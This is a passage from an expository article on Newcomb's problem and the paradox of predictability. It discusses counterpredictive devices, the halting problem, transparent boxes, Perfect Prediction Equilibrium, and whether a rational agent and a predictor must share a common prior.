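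According to Lewis and Richardson, the premise is easy to miss because "both can do enough calculation" is ambiguous. For any given avoider, there could be a predictor powerful enough to predict her, and for any given predictor, there could be an avoider powerful enough to defeat it. Neither claim implies that a single avoider could defeat every possible predictor, which Scriven needs. An avoider who could postpone her choice for as long as necessary would defeat them all. But if the predictor could also calculate without limit, neither would ever stop, and Lewis and Richardson do not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

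A real agent could have the predictor's prior and all its data and still be unable to work out its forecast before she has to choose. This matters for arguments about common priors, which usually assume that the parties know everything that follows from what they know.

### When the agent hears the prediction

An agent who is told a prediction needs hardly any calculation to make it false. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light that takes a prediction of which light it will flash, then flashes the other one. Anyone could build one, and it could be completely deterministic. More computing power doesn't help the predictor, because the box always acts after receiving the prediction.

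Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács describes a 2010 diagnosis by Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers. In their view, the paradox arises only when the predictor is part of the world, its prediction reaches the system it is about, and that system does the opposite. A predictor outside the world could foresee that the predictor inside will announce "red" and that the device will then flash green, because the device could not respond to the outside predictor's prediction.

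Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, accepts this distinction but doesn't think it explains why a predictor inside the world must fail. Ismael argues that such a predictor fails because it can never have all the information it would need. In Newtonian physics, however many past events the predictor knows about, something else could still arrive and change what happens next, so to deduce the future it would also have to know that its list of events was complete. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so information about some of the events that will affect the device may not have reached the predictor when it answers.

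This explains why nobody inside the world could predict everything, but the problem with the two lights is simpler. A predictor could know all it needs about the device and still have no correct answer to give, since predicting "red" leads to green and predicting "green" leads to red. Dorst makes a related point about measurement error. Someone could design the device to work the same way despite small disturbances, so slight ignorance of the world's state needn't leave the predictor in doubt about what the device will do.

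The predictor may even know the right answer. Suppose it always announces "red" when no announcement would come true. It can foresee this announcement, so it knows that the device will flash green. Rummens (2022) points out in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* that such a predictor has the correct prediction stored in its memory but cannot reveal it without making it false.

Newcomb's predictor acts on its forecast by filling the box or leaving it empty. This physical event in the agent's world carries the same information as an announcement would. The prediction stays hidden only because the box is opaque and the agent cannot work out what is in it. A predictor inside the world can therefore be perfect without special powers, as long as it has data or computing power that the agent lacks.

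A prediction can still be true after the agent hears it. Takács imagines a man whose computer works out his future decision from a complete description of his brain and shows him the result. Reading it changes his brain, so the description is out of date and he may decide differently, but he may also decide as predicted. For example, someone who takes both boxes whatever she expects to find in them can read "both" on the screen and still take both.

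### The halting problem

According to Takács, Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox to Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Gijsbers argues that the paradox has nothing to do with whether the predictor is part of the world or reveals its answer.

1. Suppose there is a program H that always answers this question correctly.
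2. Use H to build another program, D. When D receives the text of a program, it asks H whether that program would stop if it were given its own text as input.
3. If H answers "it stops", D runs forever. If H answers "it runs forever", D stops.
4. Now give D its own text. If H answers that D will stop, D runs forever. If H answers that D will run forever, D stops.
5. H is wrong in either case, so no such program exists.

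D contains a copy of H, so it works out H's answer without being told, as Scriven's agent does. Gijsbers infers that moving the predictor outside the world would not help if it still used a method that a system inside the world could run. That system could run it too and do the opposite of what the method predicts.

Rummens agrees that Gijsbers has found a genuine example of the paradox, but denies that every case is like it. Once the two-light device has its input, we can easily compute which light it will flash. Rummens also thinks the conditions in Gijsbers's example are too artificial for us to learn much about people from it.

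Turing's proof also leaves room for the kind of prediction Newcomb's problem needs. It shows that no single program can answer correctly about all programs. Takács's summary goes further and concludes that no deterministic system can ever be predicted, but this doesn't follow. A program that prints "both" and stops is easy to predict. If an agent has to answer within a thousand steps, a predictor with more steps available can run her program and see what she does. She can defeat a particular predictor only if she has room to run its whole method, which is Lewis and Richardson's point again. (*Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) goes further in the other direction, and holds that the paradox has no implications at all for whether deterministic systems are predictable.)

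### Transparent boxes

Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before she chooses. "Taking one box" still means taking only the box that may hold the million. The predictor fills that box by the usual rule, but its forecast must now account for what she will see. Her plan consists of one choice if she sees the million and one if she doesn't, so there are four possible plans.

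| If she sees the million | If she sees no million | Which prediction would come true? | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | "One box" | $1,000,000 |
| Both | Both | "Both" | $1,000 |
| One box | Both | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Both | One box | Neither | $1,001,000 or $0 |

The agent in the last row takes both boxes if the predictor puts the million in the box, and takes only the empty box if it doesn't. The prediction is wrong either way, however much the predictor knows. Her plan is odd, since she gives up $1,000 whenever the million is missing, but she might follow it to prove the predictor wrong.

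If the predictor is always right, either the box is full and she takes one, or it is empty and she takes both. If she follows the plan in the last row, neither can happen. So no prior can make it certain both that the predictor is never wrong and that she will follow her plan.

Even a small chance that the agent sees the box's contents limits the predictor's accuracy. If a contrary agent can look inside one time in ten, the predictor is always wrong in those cases, so it can be right at most 90% of the time.

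The agent in the third row has the opposite problem, because either prediction would come true. Accuracy alone therefore gives the predictor no reason to choose one over the other. Even if it knows her plan perfectly, it can't work out what she will do from the plan alone, because her action depends on which prediction it makes.

The predictor can avoid both problems by working out whether the agent would take one box if she saw the million, and filling the box only if she would. The third agent then gets the million. The fourth would take both boxes if she saw the million, so the predictor leaves the box empty, and she takes one box and gets nothing. The predictor is right about what she would do if she saw the million, but that is no longer a prediction of what she actually does. To work out what she would do, the predictor needs to know her decision rule, as a simulating predictor does.

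Most agents do not try to do the opposite of what was predicted. Causal and evidential reasoners take both boxes once they can see the contents. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the large-prize box empty and is right. Prediction can therefore be perfect for these agents even when the boxes are transparent, but seeing the contents removes the evidential argument for taking one box.

### Never wrong, or unable to be wrong?

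Even with an opaque box, "perfect" can mean different things. Fischer (2001), in *Critical Notice*, calls a predictor "inerrant" if it is never actually wrong and "infallible" if it is necessarily right.

A predictor can be inerrant by luck. Suppose it always predicts "both" and happens to meet only people who take both boxes. It never makes a mistake, but if one of them had taken one box, it would have been wrong and she would have got nothing. An infallible predictor would have foreseen that she would take one box, and she would have got $1,000,000. Both predictors have the same record, so nobody can tell them apart by counting successes.

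The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel discussed this subject in *Infallible predictors* (1988) and again in *Puzzles for the Will* (1998), the book Fischer was reviewing. Fischer and Sobel agree that the agent should take both boxes if the predictor is merely inerrant. Fischer thinks she should take one if it is infallible, because of a general principle he defends about practical reasoning. Sobel disagrees, and argues that Fischer's principle makes whichever choice she makes rational by default. This could happen because, if the contents of the box are already fixed and the predictor cannot be wrong, only one choice is possible for her, so there is nothing to compare it with.

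*Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* uses a weaker definition, on which a predictor is infallible if it is certain that it has in fact predicted correctly. The article argues that the belief that such infallibility affects what one should do is irrational and reflects a well-known cognitive illusion. The expected values support this. If the predictor's accuracy rises from 0.999 to 1, the evidential advantage of one-boxing rises from $997,000 to $999,000, while the causal advantage of two-boxing stays at $1,000. Neither theory's recommendation changes.

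Infallibility in Fischer's sense also concerns what the predictor would have done if the agent had chosen differently. A statement such as "if I took one box, the predictor would have expected it" is called a backtracking counterfactual, since it supposes a change in the present and infers a change in the past. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, explains that many people think the right choice depends on whether such statements are true. If they are true, taking one box seems rational, and if they are false, the dominance argument for taking both seems to succeed. Carlson argues against Fischer's claim that a two-boxer could accept the backtracking counterfactuals and still use the dominance argument.

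### Perfect Prediction Equilibrium

In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015) build a theory of games that assumes the backtracking counterfactuals are true. Each player believes that if she made a different move, the earlier players would have foreseen it and might have acted differently. Fourny and colleagues call this "one-boxer rationality".

Their theory covers finite games in which two players take turns, see every earlier move and are never indifferent between two outcomes. Nothing depends on chance. The players are rational in the one-boxer sense, and this is common knowledge. They also take the outcome of the game, and the reasoning that leads to it, to be common knowledge from the start. To find this outcome, a player works forward from the first move and discards every outcome that could not be foreseen and still happen, using two rules:

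- Discard an outcome if the player to move could do something else that is sure to leave him better off, counting only outcomes that remain. If he foresaw the outcome, he would prevent it.
- If everything that could still follow one move is better for him than everything that could follow any other, he makes that move.

In one of their examples, Peter can refuse to cooperate, which ends the game, or cooperate and leave the next move to Mary. She can then cooperate too or cheat him.

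| What happens | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Peter cooperates and Mary cooperates | 1 | 1 |
| Peter cooperates and Mary cheats | −1 | 2 |

The usual method, backward induction, starts from the last move. If Mary gets to move, she gains 2 by cheating and 1 by cooperating, so she cheats. Peter foresees that he would lose 1 by cooperating, so he refuses and both get nothing.

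The Perfect Prediction Equilibrium starts from the first move.

1. Suppose everyone knew that Peter would cooperate and Mary would cheat. Peter would get −1, and he could get 0 by refusing, so he would refuse. This outcome cannot be foreseen and still happen, so the players discard it.
2. If Peter cooperates, the only outcome left is that Mary cooperates too. Peter gets 1 from this and 0 from refusing, so he cooperates.
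3. Mary has discarded cheating, so she cooperates and both get 1.

Fourny and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has exactly one such equilibrium. It is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome is better for both players. The backward induction outcome in the example is not Pareto optimal, since both players would prefer mutual cooperation to a refusal. The difference can be larger in longer games. In one, two players take turns deciding whether to take a growing pile of money or leave it for the other. Under backward induction, the first player takes it immediately, but in the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium both players leave it until the end.

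Mary is like someone looking into a full transparent box. She can see that Peter has cooperated, so she knows what he predicted, and she could gain by proving him wrong. She doesn't, because she thinks that if she were going to cheat, he would have foreseen it and refused. The theory therefore allows perfect predictions that all the players know, but only by assuming that nobody defies them, and Scriven's agent would.

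Since each player sees the earlier moves, the theory applies directly only to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor must also prefer one correct prediction to the other. Suppose it gets 3 for correctly predicting that the agent takes one box, 2 for correctly predicting that she takes both, 1 if it leaves the box empty and she takes one, and 0 if it fills the box and she takes both. The predictor would prevent the outcome worth 0 by leaving the box empty, so the players discard that outcome. Filling the box then guarantees the predictor 3, so it fills the box and she leaves the extra $1,000 behind.

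If we swap the 3 and the 2, the predictor leaves the box empty and the agent takes both boxes. Once the players have discarded the outcome worth 0, filling the box is worth 2 to the predictor. They can then discard the outcome worth 1, so leaving the box empty is worth 3. Whether the agent takes one box therefore depends on which correct prediction the predictor would rather make. Backward induction, by contrast, has her take both boxes in either version.

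The main objection is that the theory treats the past as depending on the present choice. By the time Mary moves, Peter has already cooperated, and a causal theorist would say that she should compare only the consequences she can still affect, which are 2 for cheating and 1 for cooperating. Fourny and colleagues reply that they don't claim she can cause anything in the past. They point out that two events can depend on each other without either causing the other, and compare this to the statistical link between measurements on two entangled photons.

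But a statistical link is not enough to show that the past would have been different. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is correlated with having the lesion, but few people would say that Susan would never have had the lesion if she had decided not to smoke. Fourny and colleagues need the stronger claim that Peter would have refused if Mary had been going to cheat. They get it by assuming that both players reason like one-boxers and that this is common knowledge. If Peter believes Mary reasons this way but she reasons causally, he cooperates, she cheats, and he loses 1.

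## What changes when the priors differ?

Aumann's agreement theorem and Hoang's threshold both assume that the agent and the predictor start from the same probabilities. If their priors differ, the agent may have no reason to adopt the predictor's forecast as her own credence, even if the predictor has all her data and more. Game theorists disagree about whether two rational parties could start from different probabilities.

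### Must rational parties share a prior?

Aumann thought that two people's probabilities should differ only if their information does, a view Lederman finds in his papers from 1976 to 1998. In 1985 he argued for it by imagining people before they have learned anything, even about themselves. Nothing distinguishes one of these "empty shells" from another, so they must all have the same prior. The argument assumes that people who have no reason to differ will agree. But people who know nothing also have no reason to choose one prior over another, so two of them might choose differently.

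According to Hédoin's *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (2016), Harsanyi held that rationality determines which probabilities a person should use in a given situation, and he proposed criteria such as simplicity for finding them. Hédoin thinks this view has some appeal for lotteries and recurring natural events, but not for people's choices. Suppose Ann wants the right prior for Bob's choice. His choice depends on his own prior, so she can rely on Harsanyi's criteria only if she believes that Bob uses them too, and Bayesian reasoning doesn't establish that he does. Newcomb's predictor may have the same problem, since the agent's choice can depend on what she thinks the predictor has forecast.

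In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Gul (1998) asked what a player's prior is supposed to be. As Hédoin explains the objection, Aumann's model can be read in two ways. On one reading, the prior is what the players believed at some actual time before they received their information. Their priors then mean something, but there is no reason why they should be equal or why each player should know the others'. Gul calls this reading "distinctively non-Bayesian" and also sees a problem in the players' beliefs about their own future acts.

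On the other reading, there was no earlier time when the players held the prior. They have only their present beliefs about one another's choices, about one another's beliefs, and so on, and the prior is a compact way of writing these down. It is then unclear what it means for the players to share a prior. This reading suits most versions of Newcomb's problem, because there was never a moment when the agent and the predictor both knew nothing and had probabilities to compare.

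Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be hypothetical. In his model, which Hédoin sets out, the common prior follows from two conditions. The first is that players with the same information have the same probabilities. The second is that when a player learns something, that player updates by Bayes' rule and the others' probabilities don't change.

1. Imagine that no player has any private information. By the first condition, they all have the same probabilities.
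2. Give one player his information. By the second condition, he conditions the probabilities from step 1 on it.
3. Do the same for each of the others. Everyone's present credences now come from the probabilities in step 1, which are therefore a common prior.

Hédoin calls this defence purely formal, because the first condition already amounts to assuming a common prior. Aumann also saw no evidence or argument that people could have different priors and all know it. Hédoin finds this surprising, since people with the same information often disagree, and sports betting depends on such disagreement. Aumann's reply answers part of Gul's objection by explaining what a prior could mean for players who never had an earlier stage. But anyone who thinks two people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence will reject the first condition.

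Hédoin suggests replacing the shared prior with shared habits of reasoning. For example, a driver who sees a red light infers that the cross traffic won't stop, which is safe only if the other drivers interpret the lights as he does. Hédoin proves that if players reason alike from a situation they all recognise, and each maximises his expected payoff, we can model them as if they had a common prior. None of them needs a prior over his own acts. Bonanno and Nehring's *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information* (1996) keeps the assumption but restates it for people who have only their present beliefs and no earlier stage.

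A common prior places few restrictions on those present beliefs. *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman 2003) starts with any finite model in which the players' priors differ but give positive probability to the same states. It shows that, for any number N, another finite model with a common prior gives the players the same beliefs about the facts, the same beliefs about one another's beliefs, and so on up to level N. No finite list of questions about who believes what can therefore rule out a common prior. Aumann's theorem can still rule one out because it relies on common knowledge, which involves every level at once.

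### A different prior or a mistake?

If rational people must share a prior, then people who openly disagree about the same evidence must be making a mistake somewhere. *Correlated Equilibrium with Generalized Information Structures* (Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos, 1992) shows that we can explain players' decisions equally well by saying that they have different priors or that they share a prior and make mistakes in processing information.

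In some models, players share a common prior but handle information badly. A player may ignore bad news, forget things, or fail to imagine some possibilities. Often he takes what he hears at face value, without considering what he would have heard if things had been different.

Their example is matching pennies with a stake of $1 and six possible states. The first player wins if the coins match.

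| State | Prior | First player shows | Second player shows | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | heads | heads | first |
| 2 | 0.15 | heads | tails | second |
| 3 | 0.15 | heads | tails | second |
| 4 | 0.15 | tails | heads | second |
| 5 | 0.15 | tails | heads | second |
| 6 | 0.20 | tails | tails | first |

The second player makes no mistakes. He can tell only whether the state is in {1, 4, 5} or {2, 3, 6}, and either way he has a 60% chance of winning and expects to gain 20 cents. In state 1 the first player learns that the state is 1. In state 2 he learns only that the state is 1 or 2. He should realise that he would have known if the state were 1, so it must be 2 and he is about to lose. Instead he gives state 1 a credence of 0.20/0.35, or four sevenths, and expects to gain about 14 cents. He makes similar mistakes in states 3, 4 and 5. Both players therefore expect to gain in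 every state, although one player's gain is always the other's loss. With a common prior and no mistakes, each would expect to gain nothing in equilibrium.

Brandenburger and colleagues prove that any equilibrium with mistakes of this kind has an equivalent without mistakes, in which the players may have different priors. The players make the same choices and expect the same payoffs in both. The reverse also holds, so we can always replace different priors with a common prior and enough mistakes. Letting players also miscalculate conditional probabilities adds nothing.

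If an agent sees the result of a brain scan and doesn't change her credences, her choices may not reveal why. Her prior may make the scan irrelevant, or she may share the predictor's prior but have failed to take in the result. But the equivalence uses expected payoffs, which Aumann calculates causally, so we need a separate calculation for an evidential reasoner.

### Whose covariance matters?

Hoang proves his threshold only for a shared prior. The more general condition derived here and the examples are new. The condition uses only the agent's own credences. Let p be her credence that she will take one box, q her credence that the opaque box is full, and j her credence that both are true. As before, R is the large prize and r the small one, and p lies strictly between 0 and 1.

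1. The probability of a full box given one-boxing is j/p. Given two-boxing, it is (q − j)/(1 − p).
2. Subtracting the second from the first gives (j − pq)/(p(1 − p)).
3. If we score the act and the box as 1 or 0, as before, then j − pq is the covariance of her act and the box being full.
4. One-boxing is worth at least as much as two-boxing exactly when this covariance, divided by p(1 − p), is at least r/R.

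The predictor's prior does not appear in any step. It can affect the comparison only through what the agent believes about the forecast and about how the forecast bears on her choice.

Under Hoang's coin rule, the covariance of her act with a full box equals the covariance of her act with the forecast, ω. Let g(ω) be the credence in one-boxing she would have on learning that the forecast is ω. This covariance equals Cov(g(ω), ω). If the predictor shares her prior and has all her data, she would defer to it, so g(ω) = ω and the covariance is the forecast's variance, σ². This gives Hoang's threshold. If their priors differ, g(ω) may be quite different from ω.

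For example, suppose a predictor scans the agent's brain and finds either pattern A or pattern B. Its prior links pattern A with one-boxing, so it forecasts a 0.9 probability of one-boxing if it finds A and 0.1 if it finds B. The agent knows this and thinks the patterns are equally likely, but under her prior they are independent of her choice. If her credence in one-boxing is 0.5, learning either forecast would leave it at 0.5. The covariance between the forecast and her choice is zero, so she expects $500,000 from one box and $501,000 from both. The variance of the forecast is still 0.16, and if she wrongly used it in place of the covariance, she would value one-boxing at $639,000 more than two-boxing.

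The table keeps the same two forecasts and varies how she would respond to them.

| Her credence if she learned 0.1 | Her credence if she learned 0.9 | Covariance ÷ p(1 − p) | Value of one box | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.64 | $820,000 | $181,000 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.16 | $580,000 | $421,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.11 | $580,000 | $474,333 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
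| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.16 | $420,000 | $581,000 |

In the third row she thinks she will probably take both boxes whatever the forecast is, and her act credence of 0.25 is half the average forecast. This gap could not arise if she shared a prior with a better-informed forecaster. One-boxing still has the higher evidential value because she thinks the forecast carries some information. In the last row she thinks the forecasts are negatively correlated with her acts.

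She needs to trust the forecast only slightly to favor one box. If her act credence is 0.5, she favors one box when her credence after the higher forecast would exceed her credence after the lower one by more than 0.00125, for instance if the two would be 0.501 and 0.499. She might also trust the data more than the predictor does. Suppose the predictor forecasts either 0.4 or 0.6, and she is certain that the same data settle her choice. The ratio is then 0.2, five times what it would be if her credences matched the forecasts.

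The covariance can also be zero when the agent and the predictor share a prior. Suppose that, according to this prior, 80% of people have already made up their minds, half of them each way. Their scans show pattern A if they will take one box and B if they will take both. The other 20% are undecided. Their scans show A or B at random, and they are equally likely to choose either way, whatever the scan shows. The predictor sees only the scan, so it forecasts a probability of taking one box of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 for pattern A and 0.1 for pattern B. An agent who notices that she is undecided knows that her scan is uninformative, so she takes both boxes. The predictor doesn't know that she is undecided, and this has the same effect on her choice as a difference in priors.

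If we tell the agent how reliable the predictor is, the source of its forecasts no longer matters. Suppose she accepts that it will be right with probability 0.9 whichever act she chooses, as in Neal's version of the problem. The chance of a full box is then 0.9 if she takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both, so the ratio is 0.8 whatever prior the predictor started from. An agent who thinks the scan is irrelevant cannot accept that reliability. If the predictor had a long record of success, she could keep her view only if she treated the record as luck or if her prior gave zero probability to the scan being informative.

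### When the agent doesn't know the predictor's prior

Hoang proposes that an agent who can't assume a shared prior should assign prior probabilities to the priors the predictor might have. She can then calculate which act is better in the usual way.

In the simplest case, she gives probability s to the predictor sharing her prior and having useful data about her, and probability 1 − s to it relying on a scan she considers irrelevant. Either way, it forecasts 0.1 or 0.9, which she considers equally likely. The covariance is then 0.16 × s, and dividing by p(1 − p) = 0.25 gives 0.64 × s. One-boxing has the higher evidential value if s is above 1/640, or about 0.16%. If s is 1%, one-boxing is worth $503,200 and two-boxing is worth $497,800.

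Hoang conjectures, but has not proved, that one-boxing will look better whenever the agent gives positive probability to the predictor's actual prior and thinks the predictor is sufficiently close to omniscient.

Hoang's definition of near-omniscience requires only that the agent expects a confident forecast. If she shares the predictor's prior, she also expects that forecast to be right, but she may not if their priors differ. Suppose the scanning predictor forecasts 0.01 or 0.99, and she is certain which prior it has but still thinks the scan is irrelevant. Both of Hoang's conditions hold, even if we make the forecasts more extreme, but two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more, so the conjecture, read literally, is false.

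It can be repaired by requiring that the predictor's data would eventually settle her choice. Suppose the predictor keeps collecting such data, and its prior gives positive probability to everything that hers does. By Lévy's zero-one law, its forecast approaches 1 if she is going to take one box and 0 if she isn't, except in cases that have probability 0 under its prior and therefore under hers. By her credences, the covariance then approaches p(1 − p) and the ratio approaches 1, so for any prizes with R greater than r, one-boxing looks better given enough data. The scan never settles her choice by her credences, so the repaired version does not apply to it.

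### Agreement without a common prior

Recent work replaces the common prior with weaker or more local conditions. In *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, Hellman and Pintér (2026) use a condition on beliefs they call strong consistency, which holds exactly when no "acceptable bet" exists. A bet here is a set of payments between players that add up to zero in every state. It is acceptable if no player expects to lose in any state and at least one expects to gain in some state.

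The disagreement about the scan allows such a bet. Two onlookers make it, one with the agent's credences and one with the predictor's, so that it doesn't give the agent a reason to change her choice. The onlooker with the predictor's credences receives $100 from the other if the scan shows A and the agent takes one box, or if it shows B and she takes both. Otherwise he pays the other $200. He expects to gain 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $200 = $70. The other onlooker thinks each choice is equally likely, so he expects to gain 0.5 × $200 − 0.5 × $100 = $50. Since both expect to gain from the same bet, their beliefs are inconsistent with each other.

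The bet fails when everyone shares a prior but some people are undecided. An onlooker who knew what the agent knows would gladly bet if she was undecided, but would be certain of losing $100 if she had made up her mind. The two cases give an undecided agent the same reason to take both boxes, yet we can use the bet to distinguish different priors from different data without imagining an earlier stage.

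Stephen Morris showed that when there are finitely many states, no acceptable bet exists if and only if the players have a common prior that gives every type of every player a positive probability. Hellman and Pintér extend the betting test to infinitely many states and show that strong consistency can no longer always be expressed as a shared distribution, or even as a set of them. They give two examples in which the sets of priors compatible with the players' beliefs overlap in exactly the same way, but only one allows an acceptable bet. They see this as contributing to the dispute between Gul and Aumann, since a common prior may fail even as a convenient fiction.

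Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, replace the common prior with "local consistency". They give each party a separate set of probabilities for each thing it might learn, including things it was certain would not happen. Local consistency requires only that the parties have the same probabilities given the smallest event that both could learn and that contains the actual state.

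Their agreement theorem also requires each party to be certain of its own credences, and to treat anything it is certain of as part of its information. If it is then common certainty what credence each party has in a proposition, those credences are equal. (Common certainty is like common knowledge, but with credence 1 in place of knowledge.)

One of their examples has four states, *a* to *d*. We can read it as a prediction problem in which the agent takes one box only in state *a*. She starts out certain that the state is *a* or *b*, and the predictor starts out certain that it is *c* or *d*, so they do not share a prior. But if the predictor learned that the state was *a* or *b*, it would give each a probability of one half, as she does. When the state is *a*, its forecast and her act credence are both one half, and this is common certainty.

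Another of their examples shows that equal priors don't guarantee agreement about events with prior probability 0. Alice and Bob both start out certain of state *d*, but the actual state is *b*. Alice learns that the state is *b* or *c* and is certain of *b*. Bob learns that it is *a*, *b* or *c* and is certain of *c*. It is common certainty between them that they disagree completely. If they had treated their certainties as information, as the theorem requires, their disagreement could not have been common certainty.

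Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, do without priors altogether and use the forecasters' past accuracy instead. Two parties see different facts about each of a long series of cases. For each case they take turns announcing predictions, without revealing the facts behind them, and then learn the outcome. Two conditions take the place of the common prior:

- Each party has no "conversation swap regret". Take all the rounds in which it made a certain prediction just after the other party had made a certain prediction. No single rule from a given class, using only that party's facts, would have had a smaller squared error over those rounds.
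- If some rule that uses both parties' facts predicts better than a constant guess, then some rule that uses only one party's facts does too.

Collina and colleagues prove that the parties' final predictions are then, on average and in the long run, at least as accurate as the best rule that uses both parties' facts within a given class, such as all linear rules of limited size. The second condition excludes cases in which each party holds one random bit and the outcome depends on whether the bits match. Neither bit is useful alone, so the parties would agree on a probability of one half and never discover that together they could predict perfectly. The parties can meet the first condition with efficient algorithms, whereas exact Bayesian updating is often impractical.

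An earlier paper by some of the same researchers derived agreement from calibration conditions. When a calibrated forecaster forecasts 0.9, for example, people take one box 90% of the time. Calibration could also replace the common prior in Hoang's threshold. If the agent expects the predictor's calibration to hold in her own case, she would adopt whatever forecast she learned, so g(ω) = ω and the covariance equals σ² again. She doesn't have to know what prior the predictor used, or whether it used one.

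A predictor's good record does not by itself show that it is calibrated for a particular agent. The predictor that scans decided and undecided people is calibrated over the whole population, since 90% of the people for whom it forecasts 0.9 take one box. An agent who knows she is undecided should still ignore its forecast.
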